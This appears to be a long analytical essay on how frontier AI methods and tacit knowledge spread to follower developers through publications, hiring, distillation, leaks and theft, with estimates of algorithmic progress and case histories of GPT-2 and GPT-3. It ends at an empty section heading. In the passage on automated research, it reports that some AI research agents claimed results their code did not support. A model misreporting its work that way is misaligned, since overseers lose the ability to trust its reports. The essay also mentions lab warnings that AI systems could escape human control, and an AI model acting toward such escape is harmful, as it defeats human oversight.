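# How frontier AI know-how spreads beyond the leading labs

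## What counts as know-how, and what counts as a channel

Frontier AI know-how is everything a developer knows about building the most capable AI models: methods, code, recipes for preparing data, engineers' skills and knowledge of what failed. The few companies that train those models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are frontier labs. A developer that reaches the same capability later is a follower. Frontier labs sell access to their models but keep the models themselves, and many of the methods behind them, private.

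That privacy is partly for commercial reasons, but it also affects safety. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, the policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) pointed to documents in which the labs describe severe risks from their own systems, including help with sophisticated cyberattacks, help for amateurs planning bioterror, and even escape from human control. A cautious lab can hold such a system back or add safeguards, but even if careful companies lead, others may still learn to build the same systems.

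### Losing a model and losing the ability to make models

A trained model is a file of learned numbers, called weights, which RAND, a nonprofit American research organisation, describes as encoding the model's core capabilities. Toner estimates that the file for a leading model is probably several terabytes. Anyone who copies it can run and modify the model without the team, the months of research or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that training took.

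Someone who steals know-how does not get a model they can run right away. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report on protecting methods, calls the advantage of stolen know-how "generative" because a better way of training works for one model generation after another and can be adapted to other hardware. In that respect, some methods are worth more than any single model, but only to someone who can use them. A training recipe requires chips, data and engineers, and a thief who lacks these can at best use it to fill one gap or sell it to someone better equipped.

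In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) had already made a similar point about published research that attackers might misuse. They argued that a disclosure most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to apply the finding but not to make it themselves. By that reasoning, a lab's recipe for a giant training run is most useful to a well-funded follower with its own chips and staff. A hobbyist gains almost nothing from it, and a rival frontier lab may gain little because it would soon have worked it out anyway.

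Weights and know-how overlap a little, because someone who holds the weights can work out some of the methods that produced them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore treat securing the weights as a prerequisite for protecting the methods.

### Algorithmic insights and tacit knowledge

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define algorithmic insights as new techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve an AI system's efficiency, performance, ease of deployment or similar qualities. The definition covers both the idea and its working implementation. It excludes weights, raw datasets and computing power. It also excludes machine-learning knowledge that is already public, unless a lab has packaged that knowledge into a proprietary implementation. Toner uses "algorithmic secrets" for much the same thing, and notes that one is often just a few sentences long, perhaps only one sentence.

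The RAND authors sort insights by the stage at which a developer applies them:

- **Training insights** improve a model before or during its first, largest training run. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, belongs here. So do scaling laws, which relate performance to model size, data and computing power and so help a lab budget a run, and new ways of cleaning data in bulk.
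- **Post-training insights** apply afterwards and usually cost far less. One example is low-rank adaptation, in which a developer trains a small set of adjustments and leaves the original weights alone.
- **Inference insights** make a finished model cheaper to run or get better answers out of it. In speculative decoding, for instance, a small model drafts text and a large one checks it.

The difference in cost affects who can use a leak. A small team can apply a post-training or inference method to a model that someone else has released, but a better pretraining recipe helps only those who can pay for a pretraining run.

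Not everything a lab knows fits this scheme neatly. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in his 1967 book *The Tacit Dimension* that "we can know more than we can tell" (*Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge*). Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* gives a more exact distinction from Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who studied how nuclear weapons designers learn their trade. They define explicit knowledge as what people can put into words or symbols, and so can store, copy and send without meeting. Tacit knowledge is what nobody has put into words or symbols, and perhaps nobody can.

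An engineer who looks at the early hours of a training run and senses that it will go wrong has tacit knowledge. Some of this knowledge stays unwritten because the expert does not realise which detail a newcomer will miss, and the newcomer does not know what to ask. Working side by side solves this problem. Once somebody writes the trick down, it becomes an algorithmic insight. RAND's broad definition includes what sits in experts' minds, but it is useful to keep "insight" for what a person can write down or tell, "tacit knowledge" for the rest, and "know-how" for the whole.

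### One insight, six properties

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the post-training method that turned raw text predictors into usable assistants. People compare pairs of a model's answers and mark the better one. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements, then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Paul Christiano and colleagues published the core idea in 2017, and OpenAI described a full pipeline for language models in 2022.

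Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list four properties that affect how hard an insight is to protect (size, access, medium and observability) and two that affect its worth to a thief (transferability and shelf life). They use this method to illustrate what a stolen insight is worth, but it can also be used to test the whole list.

Size is the first thing to consider, because smaller insights are easier to take out of a lab. The idea of learning from human feedback can be explained in three sentences, so anyone who has heard it can take it elsewhere. The working pipeline is much bigger. It includes the comparison data, the instructions for the people who judge the answers, the code, and the choice of optimisation algorithm, which can determine whether training stays stable.

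Access means the number of people who need the insight to do their jobs. A handful of researchers could in principle have kept the idea to themselves, but running the pipeline takes engineers and a workforce of judges, and all of them see part of it. The method also exists in more than one medium, as an idea, a paper, code, and an engineer's sense of when the reward model is steering training in the wrong direction. The idea can spread through conversation, the paper through downloads, the code through a copied repository, and the engineer's judgment when another employer hires the engineer. The RAND paper cites this variety of forms and routes as its reason for not matching particular protections to particular kinds of insight.

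Observability is how much an outsider can infer from the product. If a chatbot follows instructions where its predecessor rambled, an outsider can infer that the developer changed something after the first training run, but not which kinds of answers the developer told its judges to prefer.

The method is about as transferable as an insight can be. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that an adversary who obtained the core techniques before publication would not have gained a deployable model, but could have greatly improved any language model it was able to train. They add that this advantage would have compounded with each generation.

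Know-how loses its value when somebody else finds the same thing or when something better replaces it. The bare idea stopped being exclusive when it was published in 2017. Parts of the pipeline have since become replaceable, as a later technique, direct preference optimisation, does without the separate reward model. A Texas case shows how abruptly this can happen. *What happens to a trade secret when technology moves on?* (Brown, 2026) describes CreateAI, a developer of self-driving trucks that had built an elaborate scheme for labelling road images to train convolutional networks, an older design for image recognition. A rival founded by its former chief executive used a transformer, which needed far less labelling by hand. In September 2026 an appeals court accepted evidence that the old labelling conventions were of little use to the new design. The court was only reviewing the refusal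 of a temporary injunction, so it set no general rule about obsolete secrets.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong correlation between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend. Experts at their workshop said that a valuable but compact insight like the transformer's attention mechanism could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

### Two tests for a channel

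A channel is a route by which know-how passes from a frontier lab to someone outside it. Independent discovery, where a follower finds the method for itself, is therefore not a channel. An existence proof is a borderline case. It is public evidence that something can be done, with no account of how, so followers learn from the lab only that the search is worthwhile. The U.S. Department of Justice's *1136. Defenses*, part of an archived manual for prosecutors, quotes the Supreme Court's observation that a product in public use alerts competitors that a solution exists and may encourage them to look harder for it.

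We can sort channels by whether the holder authorised the transfer and whether the recipient did wrong to get the know-how. Authorisation here means permission for the know-how to leave. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat an employee who passes a method to an outsider as acting without authorisation, even if the employee had every right to see it. American trade secret law provides a standard for wrongdoing. Under the United States Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, espionage and inducing someone to break a duty of secrecy. Reverse engineering and independent derivation are lawful.

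| Channel | Did the lab authorise the transfer? | Did the recipient do wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Publications | Yes | No |
| Informal disclosure | Sometimes; people say more than their employers would like | Usually not |
| Researchers who change jobs | The lab let them learn, not teach a rival | Not by hiring skill; yes by inducing them to bring secrets |
| Shared suppliers and investors | Yes, for a limited purpose | Only if someone knowingly exceeds that purpose |
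| Training on another lab's outputs | The lab sold the outputs and forbade this use | Unsettled |
| Leaks | No | Not by stumbling on them; possibly by using them |
| Theft | No | Yes |

Whether the lab agreed to a transfer and whether the recipient acted improperly indicate who could stop it. A lab can end an authorised transfer by changing its own policy, and courts and prosecutors have grounds to act when the recipient did wrong. Transfers are harder to stop when the lab never agreed and the recipient did nothing improper, because the lab then has little to rely on except its own discipline. Neither distinction measures how much a follower learns, which can be as much through proper channels as through improper ones.

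An engineer may learn at one lab, after months of expensive runs, that a promising method breaks down at scale. If somebody at the engineer's next lab proposes the same method, the engineer can advise against it from memory. The old lab never authorised that advice, yet the engineer copied nothing. In *Protecting “What Not to Do” as a Negative Trade Secret*, Mar and Pardini (2022) ask whether Thomas Edison's assistant, who leaves for a competitor knowing 10,000 ways not to make a light bulb, must try them all again.

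California courts generally protect secret knowledge of what fails. But *The General Knowledge, Skill, and Experience Paradox* (Hrdy, 2019) points out that courts in all fifty states refuse to treat an employee's general knowledge, skill and experience as a trade secret, and a lesson from a failed run can fit both descriptions. In practice, judges ask how specific the claim is. Mar and Pardini contrast a software company, whose claim to know what does and does not work in its field the court found too nebulous, with the drug maker Genentech, which won a preliminary injunction after alleging that the defendants had downloaded hundreds of confidential documents. An engineer who only remembers what failed is probably legally safe, but one who took the experiment logs is not. There are exceptions, however. Jones Day's *Severed Knowledge* (2025) recounts a 2002 Connecticut case in which a court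 kept an employee from a new job partly because of what that person knew about dead ends.

Even when an employee has taken secrets, the new employer is not necessarily liable. In June 2026 a federal judge dismissed a suit by Elon Musk's company xAI against OpenAI because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer to misappropriate secrets (The Straits Times, *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI*, 2026).

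Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, is hard to classify under either test. The follower pays to query the lab's model through its API, the interface for outside software, and the lab willingly answers, but its terms of service forbid using the answers to build a competitor. Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* describes two readings. Buying a product to study it is textbook reverse engineering, but a customer who breaks an agreement is not an ordinary reverse engineer, and whether the breach makes the means improper is an open question. The law firm also raises the case of a startup that innocently builds on a free model which another company had distilled in breach of such terms.

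### The argument for secrecy

Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs* is an early and forceful call to guard both weights and algorithmic secrets, on the ground that a lead is worth little if a rival state can steal it. The broader hope, that cautious leaders could keep dangerous capability to themselves by keeping their methods secret, rests on five premises:

1. Followers need the leaders' know-how.
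2. That know-how reaches them through channels.
3. Labs and governments can close the channels.
4. Closing one channel does not push the traffic into another.
5. The cost is bearable.

This argument also depends on the weights staying secure, since a follower with a stolen model already has the capability.

"Need" in premise 1 can mean that followers would never catch up alone, or only that they would take longer. If they would only take longer, secrecy gives the leaders extra time, and its value depends on how they use it. The LessWrong essay *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* doubts that the labs have much "secret sauce", because models with public weights are not far behind closed ones despite less computing power and worse data. But followers may be close either because the know-how is easy to rediscover or because it has been reaching them all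 along.

On premise 2, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) observes that when labs stopped sharing even basic details of their models, efficiency gains spread mainly through employees who switched companies. If that is still true, premise 3 is harder to defend. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) points out that nondisclosure agreements and trade secret law can limit the disclosure of specific information, but tacit expertise and general lessons move with the people who have them.

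Premise 4 can fail in two ways. A follower that loses access to a model has more reason to hire the people who built it, or to break in. Defenders can also misplace their effort. As distillation drew attention in Washington, Toner worried that a narrow campaign against it could take resources away from other threats.

The harm in premise 5 affects the labs first, because their researchers work faster when they can talk freely, and the strictest protections would change how they work altogether. The public could also be harmed if companies cite trade secrets as a reason to tell governments nothing about the risks of their systems. Toner thinks the harm to the public is avoidable, because test results, safety analyses and the goals that developers train into their models overlap very little with the secrets a competitor would want.

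## Whether followers need the leaders' know-how

A follower that lacks a leader's methods can try to catch up by buying more chips and training for longer. Whether that works depends on how much of a frontier model's quality comes from compute, the amount of calculation used to train it, and how much from methods that only its developer has. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tried to measure this split in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*

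### Compute against secret sauce

The three MIT researchers collected 809 language models that came out between October 2022 and March 2025. For each they recorded the training compute and the score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They then fitted an equation in which four things add up to a model's score:

score = compute + release period + developer + remainder

The score is in log-odds, ln(*p*/(1−*p*)) for a share *p* of correct answers, and compute enters as a logarithm. The period term captures progress that the whole field shares. The developer term is the "secret sauce", meaning whatever lets one company systematically get more from the same compute, whether through fine-tuning, good data, a larger model to learn from, or better engineering. The remainder is specific to the individual model.

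Since all the terms are on one scale, each can be converted into an equivalent amount of compute. Ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, and moving from the first period (up to September 2023) to the last (from July 2024) adds 0.69. The shared progress therefore had the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5.

Mertens and colleagues divided up the differences between models using a Shapley decomposition, which adds the factors to the regression in every possible order and averages how much each one improves the fit. Across all 809 models, compute accounted for 32% of the variation, the developer for about 14% and shared progress for roughly 7%, leaving nearly half unexplained. Among ten major developers alone, compute's share rose to 45%.

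The much higher figure for the frontier, 80 to 90%, comes from a separate calculation. The researchers took the best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, and the best of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and broke each score into its parts. Compute made up 77% of Llama 2 70B's score and 88% of GPT-4.5's. Training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold between the two models, which by itself would have added 2.9 to the log-odds, but the actual rise was 2.5. Shared progress added 0.7 and the change of developer only 0.3, while GPT-4.5's inefficiency by OpenAI's standards subtracted 1.3.

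Below the frontier, methods matter far more. Among major developers, the compute needed to score 15% on the test fell 50-fold over the period. With small developers included, it fell 8,000-fold. Shared progress and secret sauce contributed about equally to the 50-fold drop. Microsoft used compute about 61 times as efficiently as small developers did, and DeepSeek 2.3 times as efficiently. Microsoft's figure is probably due in large part to its small Phi models, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives as a good example of training on synthetic data (text written by other models). If so, some of the secret sauce is other models' output. Even within a single company, models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th.

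The data behind the frontier result are worst for the closed labs, whose secrets are at issue. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the compute behind their large models, so Mertens and colleagues relied on estimates from a website, LifeArchitect.ai. Compute still dominated when they dropped those models, but doing so also removed most of the evidence about closed labs. In the main regression, the developer terms for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI convert to advantages of roughly nine- to thirteenfold over small developers. The standard errors are nearly as large as the estimates, so the true advantage could be nonexistent or much larger.

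The study also leaves out most of what labs now do after the first training run. It excludes reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because nobody had published how much compute they use to answer. Adding ten of them back made progress at the frontier less dependent on scale, though scale remained the largest factor. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that for 18 months its gains came from post-training and from more compute for reinforcement learning. A measure based on pretraining compute would barely change in that time.

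Finally, using compute well takes know-how. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, argue that model research has mattered mainly because it made bigger runs possible. As runs grow, training becomes unstable, memory runs out and some chips sit idle while others finish. A lab that has learned to prevent these problems appears in the regression only as a lab with more compute. A follower could buy the same chips and fail to use them well, so the 80 to 90% figure probably overstates what money alone can buy.

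### How fast methods improve

The value of a lead in methods depends on how quickly methods improve. The usual figure is threefold a year, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite in their RAND report. It is based on language models from 2012 to 2023, a period in which the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. Epoch AI gives a wide 95% interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold. The original estimate also assumed that all labs had equally good methods at any time, which is clearly false. According to the critic Parker Whitfill, correcting for this could make the growth rate up to nine times slower.

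Newer estimates are mostly higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single capability scale and estimated sixfold a year. To separate methods from compute, they needed families of models built with the same recipe at different sizes. They had only three, all from Meta, and the results ranged from no gain to 50-fold depending on the family. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates about 3.5-fold from the length of the tasks that models can complete, a measure that includes post-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold. Epoch AI's best guess, which also includes post-training, is tenfold, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold, though it admits that the evidence is shoddy.

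Small experiments give much lower numbers. Patel and Han trained small models using combinations of public model recipes and training data for each year from 2019 to 2025. Over the whole period, better data reduced the compute needed 12-fold and better recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. The combined reduction was 1.57-fold a year. Because the recipes and data were public, this figure is closer to what any competent follower could have achieved.

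One reason for the discrepancy may be that some methods help more in bigger runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, took a small modern transformer and swapped its components for older ones. Together, the components they tested improved efficiency less than tenfold. Compared with the LSTM, the design it replaced, the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy performance target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the training compute typical of notable models in 2023, which was far less than the largest runs used, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold efficiency gain since 2012, or about 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from the move to transformers and a better rule for balancing model size against data, both of which help more as compute grows. The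 total is uncertain because the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. The finding that gains grow with scale seems more secure, and it means that large developers have gained more from new methods than small ones.

This seems to contradict Mertens and colleagues, who found that secret sauce has the strongest effect in small models. I think both findings can hold, because they concern different kinds of know-how. Gundlach and colleagues mostly tested architecture, whereas the small, efficient models in the MIT data could also benefit from careful data selection and from learning from larger models. Patel and Han suspect that data selection helps small models most, since they have no capacity to waste on junk data. A leaked architecture would then help rich followers more than poor ones, while a leaked data recipe would do the reverse.

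### What a complete leak would be worth

Suppose a leader trains with ten times a follower's compute and is one year ahead in methods, which become three times as efficient each year. The leader is then 30-fold ahead in effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. If all its methods leak at once, the lead falls to tenfold.

Ho and colleagues found that capability rises roughly in line with the logarithm of training compute, so logarithms are the right way to compare the two gaps. The logarithm of 30 is 1.48 and that of 10 is 1. The leak closes 0.48 of 1.48, or about a third of the gap, and two thirds of it remains because the follower still has fewer chips. With other estimates of the yearly gain the answer changes a good deal:

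| Yearly gain from methods | Source of the estimate | Leader's total lead | Share of the gap that a complete leak closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57-fold | Patel and Han | 16-fold | 16% |
| 2.1-fold | Gundlach and colleagues | 21-fold | 24% |
| 3-fold | Brass-Gershovich and colleagues | 30-fold | 32% |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues | 60-fold | 44% |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI | 100-fold | 50% |

The same calculation can be done in months. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. A follower that keeps up that pace and also improves its methods threefold a year gains 15-fold annually. It would reach the leader's present capability in about 15 months without the leak and about ten months with it, a saving of five months. A follower that cannot get more chips gains only threefold a year, from better methods. It would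 need 3.1 years without the leak and 2.1 years with it, a saving of one year.

This suggests that premise 1 holds only in its weaker sense: followers can reach the same level without the leader's know-how, but later. The example may overstate how much a leak helps, because it assumes that the methods work as well at a tenth of the compute, which the transformer results make doubtful, and that the follower has the people to put them into practice. But it also counts only one leak, while the leader keeps finding new methods, and a channel that stays open would pass those on too.

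Whether five months or a year matters depends on what secrecy is for. Pilz, Heim and Brown, in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects of more efficient training. Under the access effect, a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more developers can reach it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Under the performance effect, a given budget buys a better model, so the biggest spender also advances. They imagine three developers with large, medium and tiny fixed budgets, who reach a new capability in that order. By the time the smallest developer reaches it, the largest is well past it.

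Efficiency gains that everyone shares don't change the ranking of labs, which is reassuring to a lab that cares about its commercial lead but not to someone worried about a particular danger. If models can help design a pathogen once they reach a certain level of performance, the danger depends on when each developer reaches that level, and hardly on how far ahead the leader is by then. The leader might use its better model for defence, but Pilz, Heim and Brown doubt that this works everywhere, because a very capable protein model may not find a cure for a biological agent that a somewhat weaker model designed. The MIT result below the frontier is therefore more important for safety than the headline result about the frontier. Methods were a large part of why old capabilities became cheap, and keeping methods secret could slow that process if followers don't discover them independently.

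### Finding the same thing again

The statistics above cannot show whether followers need the leaders' know-how. The 7.5-fold shared gain in Mertens and colleagues' regression is what the field as a whole acquired, whether by reading papers, hiring people or having the same idea independently. Ho and colleagues found the top ten models within 0.2 units of one another on a scale where the frontier moves 0.55 units a year, which puts several labs a few months apart at most. Either leaks or rediscovery could explain that closeness, as well as the small gap between open and closed models.

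Whether a follower learned a method from the leading lab or worked it out independently has to be judged one method at a time. Dates help, because a team that began before anyone outside the leading lab could have known the idea did not get it from there. Records of failure also help, because a team that works something out usually makes failed attempts that a team told the answer can skip. Arbitrary details may be the best evidence, since two groups can easily arrive at the same principle independently but are unlikely to choose the same odd constant or make the same harmless mistake. Courts can demand such records in a lawsuit, but outsiders rarely see them, so for most AI methods nobody can say with confidence how followers got them.

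Many cases also combine learning from the leaders with independent work. When OpenAI released o1, other developers learned that training a model to reason at length was worth trying. Some had reasoning models of their own within months, though they may have worked out the details themselves.

Some methods are much harder to rediscover than others. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an improvement whose value grows with compute can look modest in a small experiment, and might even look harmful. Epoch AI also quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good in small runs and disappoint in large ones. A follower with a tenth of the compute can think of the same ideas but may lack the compute to test which ones work at scale. The most useful thing it could get from the leader may therefore be a short list of the ideas that worked in a large run. Data recipes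 are easier to rediscover, since Patel and Han could measure the benefit of better filtering in runs that were tiny by industrial standards.

The usual reference on how long industrial secrets normally last is a 1985 survey of 100 American firms by the economist Edwin Mansfield, which asked how soon rivals learned what the firms were doing. Rivals generally learned of a decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and they learned in detail what it was and how it worked within about a year. The one-year lead in the example is therefore about what an ordinary manufacturer could expect forty years ago. If efficiency triples each year, a lead of 12 to 18 months amounts to a three- to fivefold advantage in efficiency.

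Later work that used citations found longer delays. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* reports typical lags between firms of 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. But a citation appears only after a rival has absorbed the idea, built on it and written up the result, while Mansfield asked when the rival found out. His figures are the better baseline here, though managers were estimating what their competitors knew.

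### When AI systems do the research

All of these delays come from a period when rediscovery took up scarce experts' time, but that is changing. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well AI models choose experiments and interpret results in *TasteVal*. They wrote eight new research tasks, on subjects such as curating training data and fine-tuning, and kept them unpublished so that no model could have seen the answers. The model under test proposed each experiment, and a second, fixed model wrote the code and ran it on one Nvidia H100 chip, with a budget of 40 chip-hours. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt at each task set the standard.

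Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as that standard, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. Among the best models, this efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then. The quality of the final result still doubles roughly every 15 months.

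Jaffe and Sherburn had a model with access to the research literature classify 540 of the AI-generated solutions by novelty. Most either tuned a known recipe or combined known parts, a minority changed a part, and none contained a new part. Around 1,600 further experiments from the most successful runs gave the same result. The human experts also invented nothing on these tasks, and 72% of their solutions were combinations of known parts. These findings might reassure a lab that hopes to stay ahead by having original ideas, but they should not reassure one that hopes to keep its existing ideas secret. A follower only has to find what somebody has already found, and recombining known parts will often be enough. Patel and Han cite a remark by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that past improvements in training data look like the kind of thing automated researchers could find by trial.

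There are good reasons to be cautious about the 2.3 figure. The tasks could be scored quickly and cleanly, which is seldom true of real research. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring function on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tried fell by roughly half, although with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. The strongest human experts measured how much results varied by chance and ignored improvements smaller than that, while one leading model rarely repeated experiments to check for this variation. *rTaste* (2026), a test in which agents choose what to investigate, cites studies of research agents that failed to finish experiments, reported results their code did not support, or misjudged when they had enough evidence. Experiments on one chip also will not show which methods still work at scale, which is the knowledge followers find hardest to get.

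The leaders also have automated researchers, and they get the newest ones first. If efficiency keeps doubling every three months, a follower whose best available model is six months behind gets a quarter as much out of each hour of experiments. The follower would still search for the leader's current methods much faster than it does today, but the leader would be looking for new ones during the same months.

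## Published papers and technical reports

Other labs do not have to search for a method that a leading lab has already published. Google's researchers described the transformer in a 2017 paper, and competitors built on it without hiring anyone from Google or breaking any rule. Labs can also stop this kind of spread more easily than any other, by not publishing.

### What readers learn from a paper

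In March 2022 DeepMind, Google's AI lab, published a new rule for dividing a compute budget between the size of a model and the amount of text it trains on. Rivals could read the result without paying for the experiments. Developers had been building models too large for their data, and correcting this produced part of the efficiency gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 study by Ben Cottier for the think tank Rethink Priorities, estimates that the rule cuts the compute needed to match OpenAI's GPT-3 to about a third.

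Besides the idea, a good paper gives the hyperparameters, which are numbers a developer must choose before training starts, such as how strongly the model adjusts after each batch of text. Finding good values means training many trial versions of the model. Cottier estimates that a full list of good values saves 8% of the compute needed to replicate a model like GPT-3, with a 90% interval of 1 to 20%.

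Evidence that an idea works can be more useful than the settings. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of adding three-digit numbers. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters (weights) got less than 1% of the sums right. The 13-billion version got 8% right, and the full 175-billion version got 80%. A follower who could afford only small experiments would have had little reason to expect the jump. Once OpenAI had published the result, nobody else had to risk millions of dollars to discover it.

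Papers seldom include the data, the code, the failed attempts or a usable description of the infrastructure, and they cannot include tacit knowledge. Cottier examined nine large language models. The developers published the architecture, training process and hyperparameters for all nine, but they kept the training code private for five and released the full dataset for only one. OpenAI never explained the software it used to train GPT-3, and a team at Nvidia spent time working out and publishing a substitute. Meta was unusually open about failures when it built OPT-175B, its own copy of GPT-3, and released the logbook of the training run, which recorded the crashes.

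A few developers release everything. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and gave away the weights, the data and the training code. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 is at the opposite extreme, with results but almost nothing about how the company got them.

| What the developer releases | Example | What a follower still has to supply |
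|---|---|---|
| Test results | GPT-4 (2023) | The method, settings, data, code and engineering |
| Results and the general idea | OpenAI's o1 (2024) | Settings, data, code and engineering |
| The idea and its settings | GPT-3 (2020) | Data, code and engineering |
| Settings, training code and, on request, weights | OPT-175B (2022) | Much of the data, and engineering |
| Weights, data and training code | The Swiss national model | Chips and people who can use them |

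### Holding back GPT-2

OpenAI made the first well-known attempt to withhold a language model in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2 but released only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters. It feared that people would use the larger ones for fake news, impersonation and spam. The 355-million version followed in May, the 774-million in August and the full 1.5-billion in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that the nine-month delay gave OpenAI time to study each release before the next and the public time to adapt.

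OpenAI published the method immediately but withheld the weights. Cottier's *Drivers of large language model diffusion* (2022) quotes the policy researcher Toby Shevlane as saying that OpenAI thought the trained model would be the hardest part for bad actors to recreate, and assumed that its paper contained no truly novel insight.

Before OpenAI had finished its nine-month staged release of GPT-2, Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, and a group of students at Brown University had each replicated the model. Leahy decided not to publish his version after talking to other researchers. The Brown group published theirs, partly to show that replication was feasible. In September 2019 Nvidia released Megatron, a set of programs for training large models across many chips, and one of the Brown students told Shevlane that with this code and enough money a high-school student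 could do it. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that secrecy could no longer protect the larger versions, since OpenAI had already described the model and released a small one.

It is hard to tell whether the delay prevented any harm. OpenAI monitored public forums and found some talk of misuse but little sign that anyone was acting on it. It also admitted it could not see what states or sophisticated criminals were doing.

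### Rebuilding GPT-3

OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper in May 2020. The paper gave the architecture and settings, but OpenAI kept the weights private and sold access through an API. According to Ganguli and colleagues, a burst of announcements of models with 100 to 530 billion parameters followed about a year later. Their timeline includes models from AI21 Labs in Israel, Naver in South Korea, and Baidu, Huawei and Inspur in China, as well as DeepMind, Google, and Microsoft working with Nvidia. They attribute the rush to money and prestige. Scaling laws had also made the investment less risky.

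Announcement dates don't reliably show how quickly the best followers moved. DeepMind finished training its Gopher model in December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper, but did not announce it for another year. Cottier regards Gopher as the first model better than GPT-3. Meta was the first to succeed in deliberately copying GPT-3, releasing OPT-175B in May 2022, 23 months after GPT-3 by Cottier's count. On 14 tests, OPT-175B scored about 2% worse on average than GPT-3. EleutherAI, a volunteer collective Leahy had co-founded, also tried to copy GPT-3 but got only as far as a 20-billion-parameter model, about a ninth of the size.

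Training a model like GPT-3 had become much cheaper by the time Meta built OPT-175B. Cottier estimates that the final training run cost $12 million for GPT-3 and $1.7 million for OPT-175B, or $49 million and $6 million with trial runs and experiments included. OpenAI's core team had 25 people and Meta's had 11. Much of the difference came from newer chips, which were up to six times as efficient, and some of the rest came from software and methods that others had published in the meantime.

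Cottier traced code from Nvidia's Megatron project to OPT-175B, EleutherAI's model, AI21's Jurassic-1 and BLOOM, an open model from an international collaboration. EleutherAI also took its hyperparameters from the GPT-3 paper because it could not afford to search for its own. Cottier calls this process a diffusion cascade, in which each release of a tool, dataset or smaller model supplies something the original developer kept private, until others can build the private model themselves. Guarding only a model's weights and main method does not stop the cascade.

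Each published piece seems to have saved weeks or months, with more going to the weaker teams:

| What was published or missing | Who it affected | Estimated effect (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's hyperparameters, published | EleutherAI | Saved one month (zero to three months) |
| Open training code, missing | EleutherAI | Cost two months (one to six months) |
| Open training code, missing | Meta | Cost two weeks (one to six weeks) |
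| Large datasets and the code to prepare them, missing | EleutherAI | Cost four weeks (one to ten weeks) |

These numbers are small compared with 23 months. Cottier concludes that the price of compute was the main obstacle, followed by a shortage of engineers who had trained large models. In the two years after the paper, apparently no university, volunteer group or very small company built a publicly known model of GPT-3's class on its own, although they could all read how OpenAI had done it.

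Google and DeepMind already had the chips, engineers and data for a model like GPT-3, but they were slow to see how useful it would be and how predictably it would improve with size. Cottier's best guess is that knowing about GPT-3 brought their work forward by six months, with an interval of one to 18 months. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher at DeepMind, told Cottier that colleagues there had already begun scaling up language models, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push".

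The paper may have contributed little even to that push. Public excitement took off later, when people with access to the API began posting demonstrations on Twitter, and Cottier could not separate the effects of the paper, the publicity and whatever rival labs had heard privately. For the strongest followers, then, GPT-3 mostly showed that such a model could be built. They would probably have been only slightly slower if OpenAI had left out every hyperparameter.

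All these estimates are one researcher's judgments. Cottier consulted about 17 people with experience building large language models, and warns that many of the figures could be far off.

### How the leading labs stopped publishing

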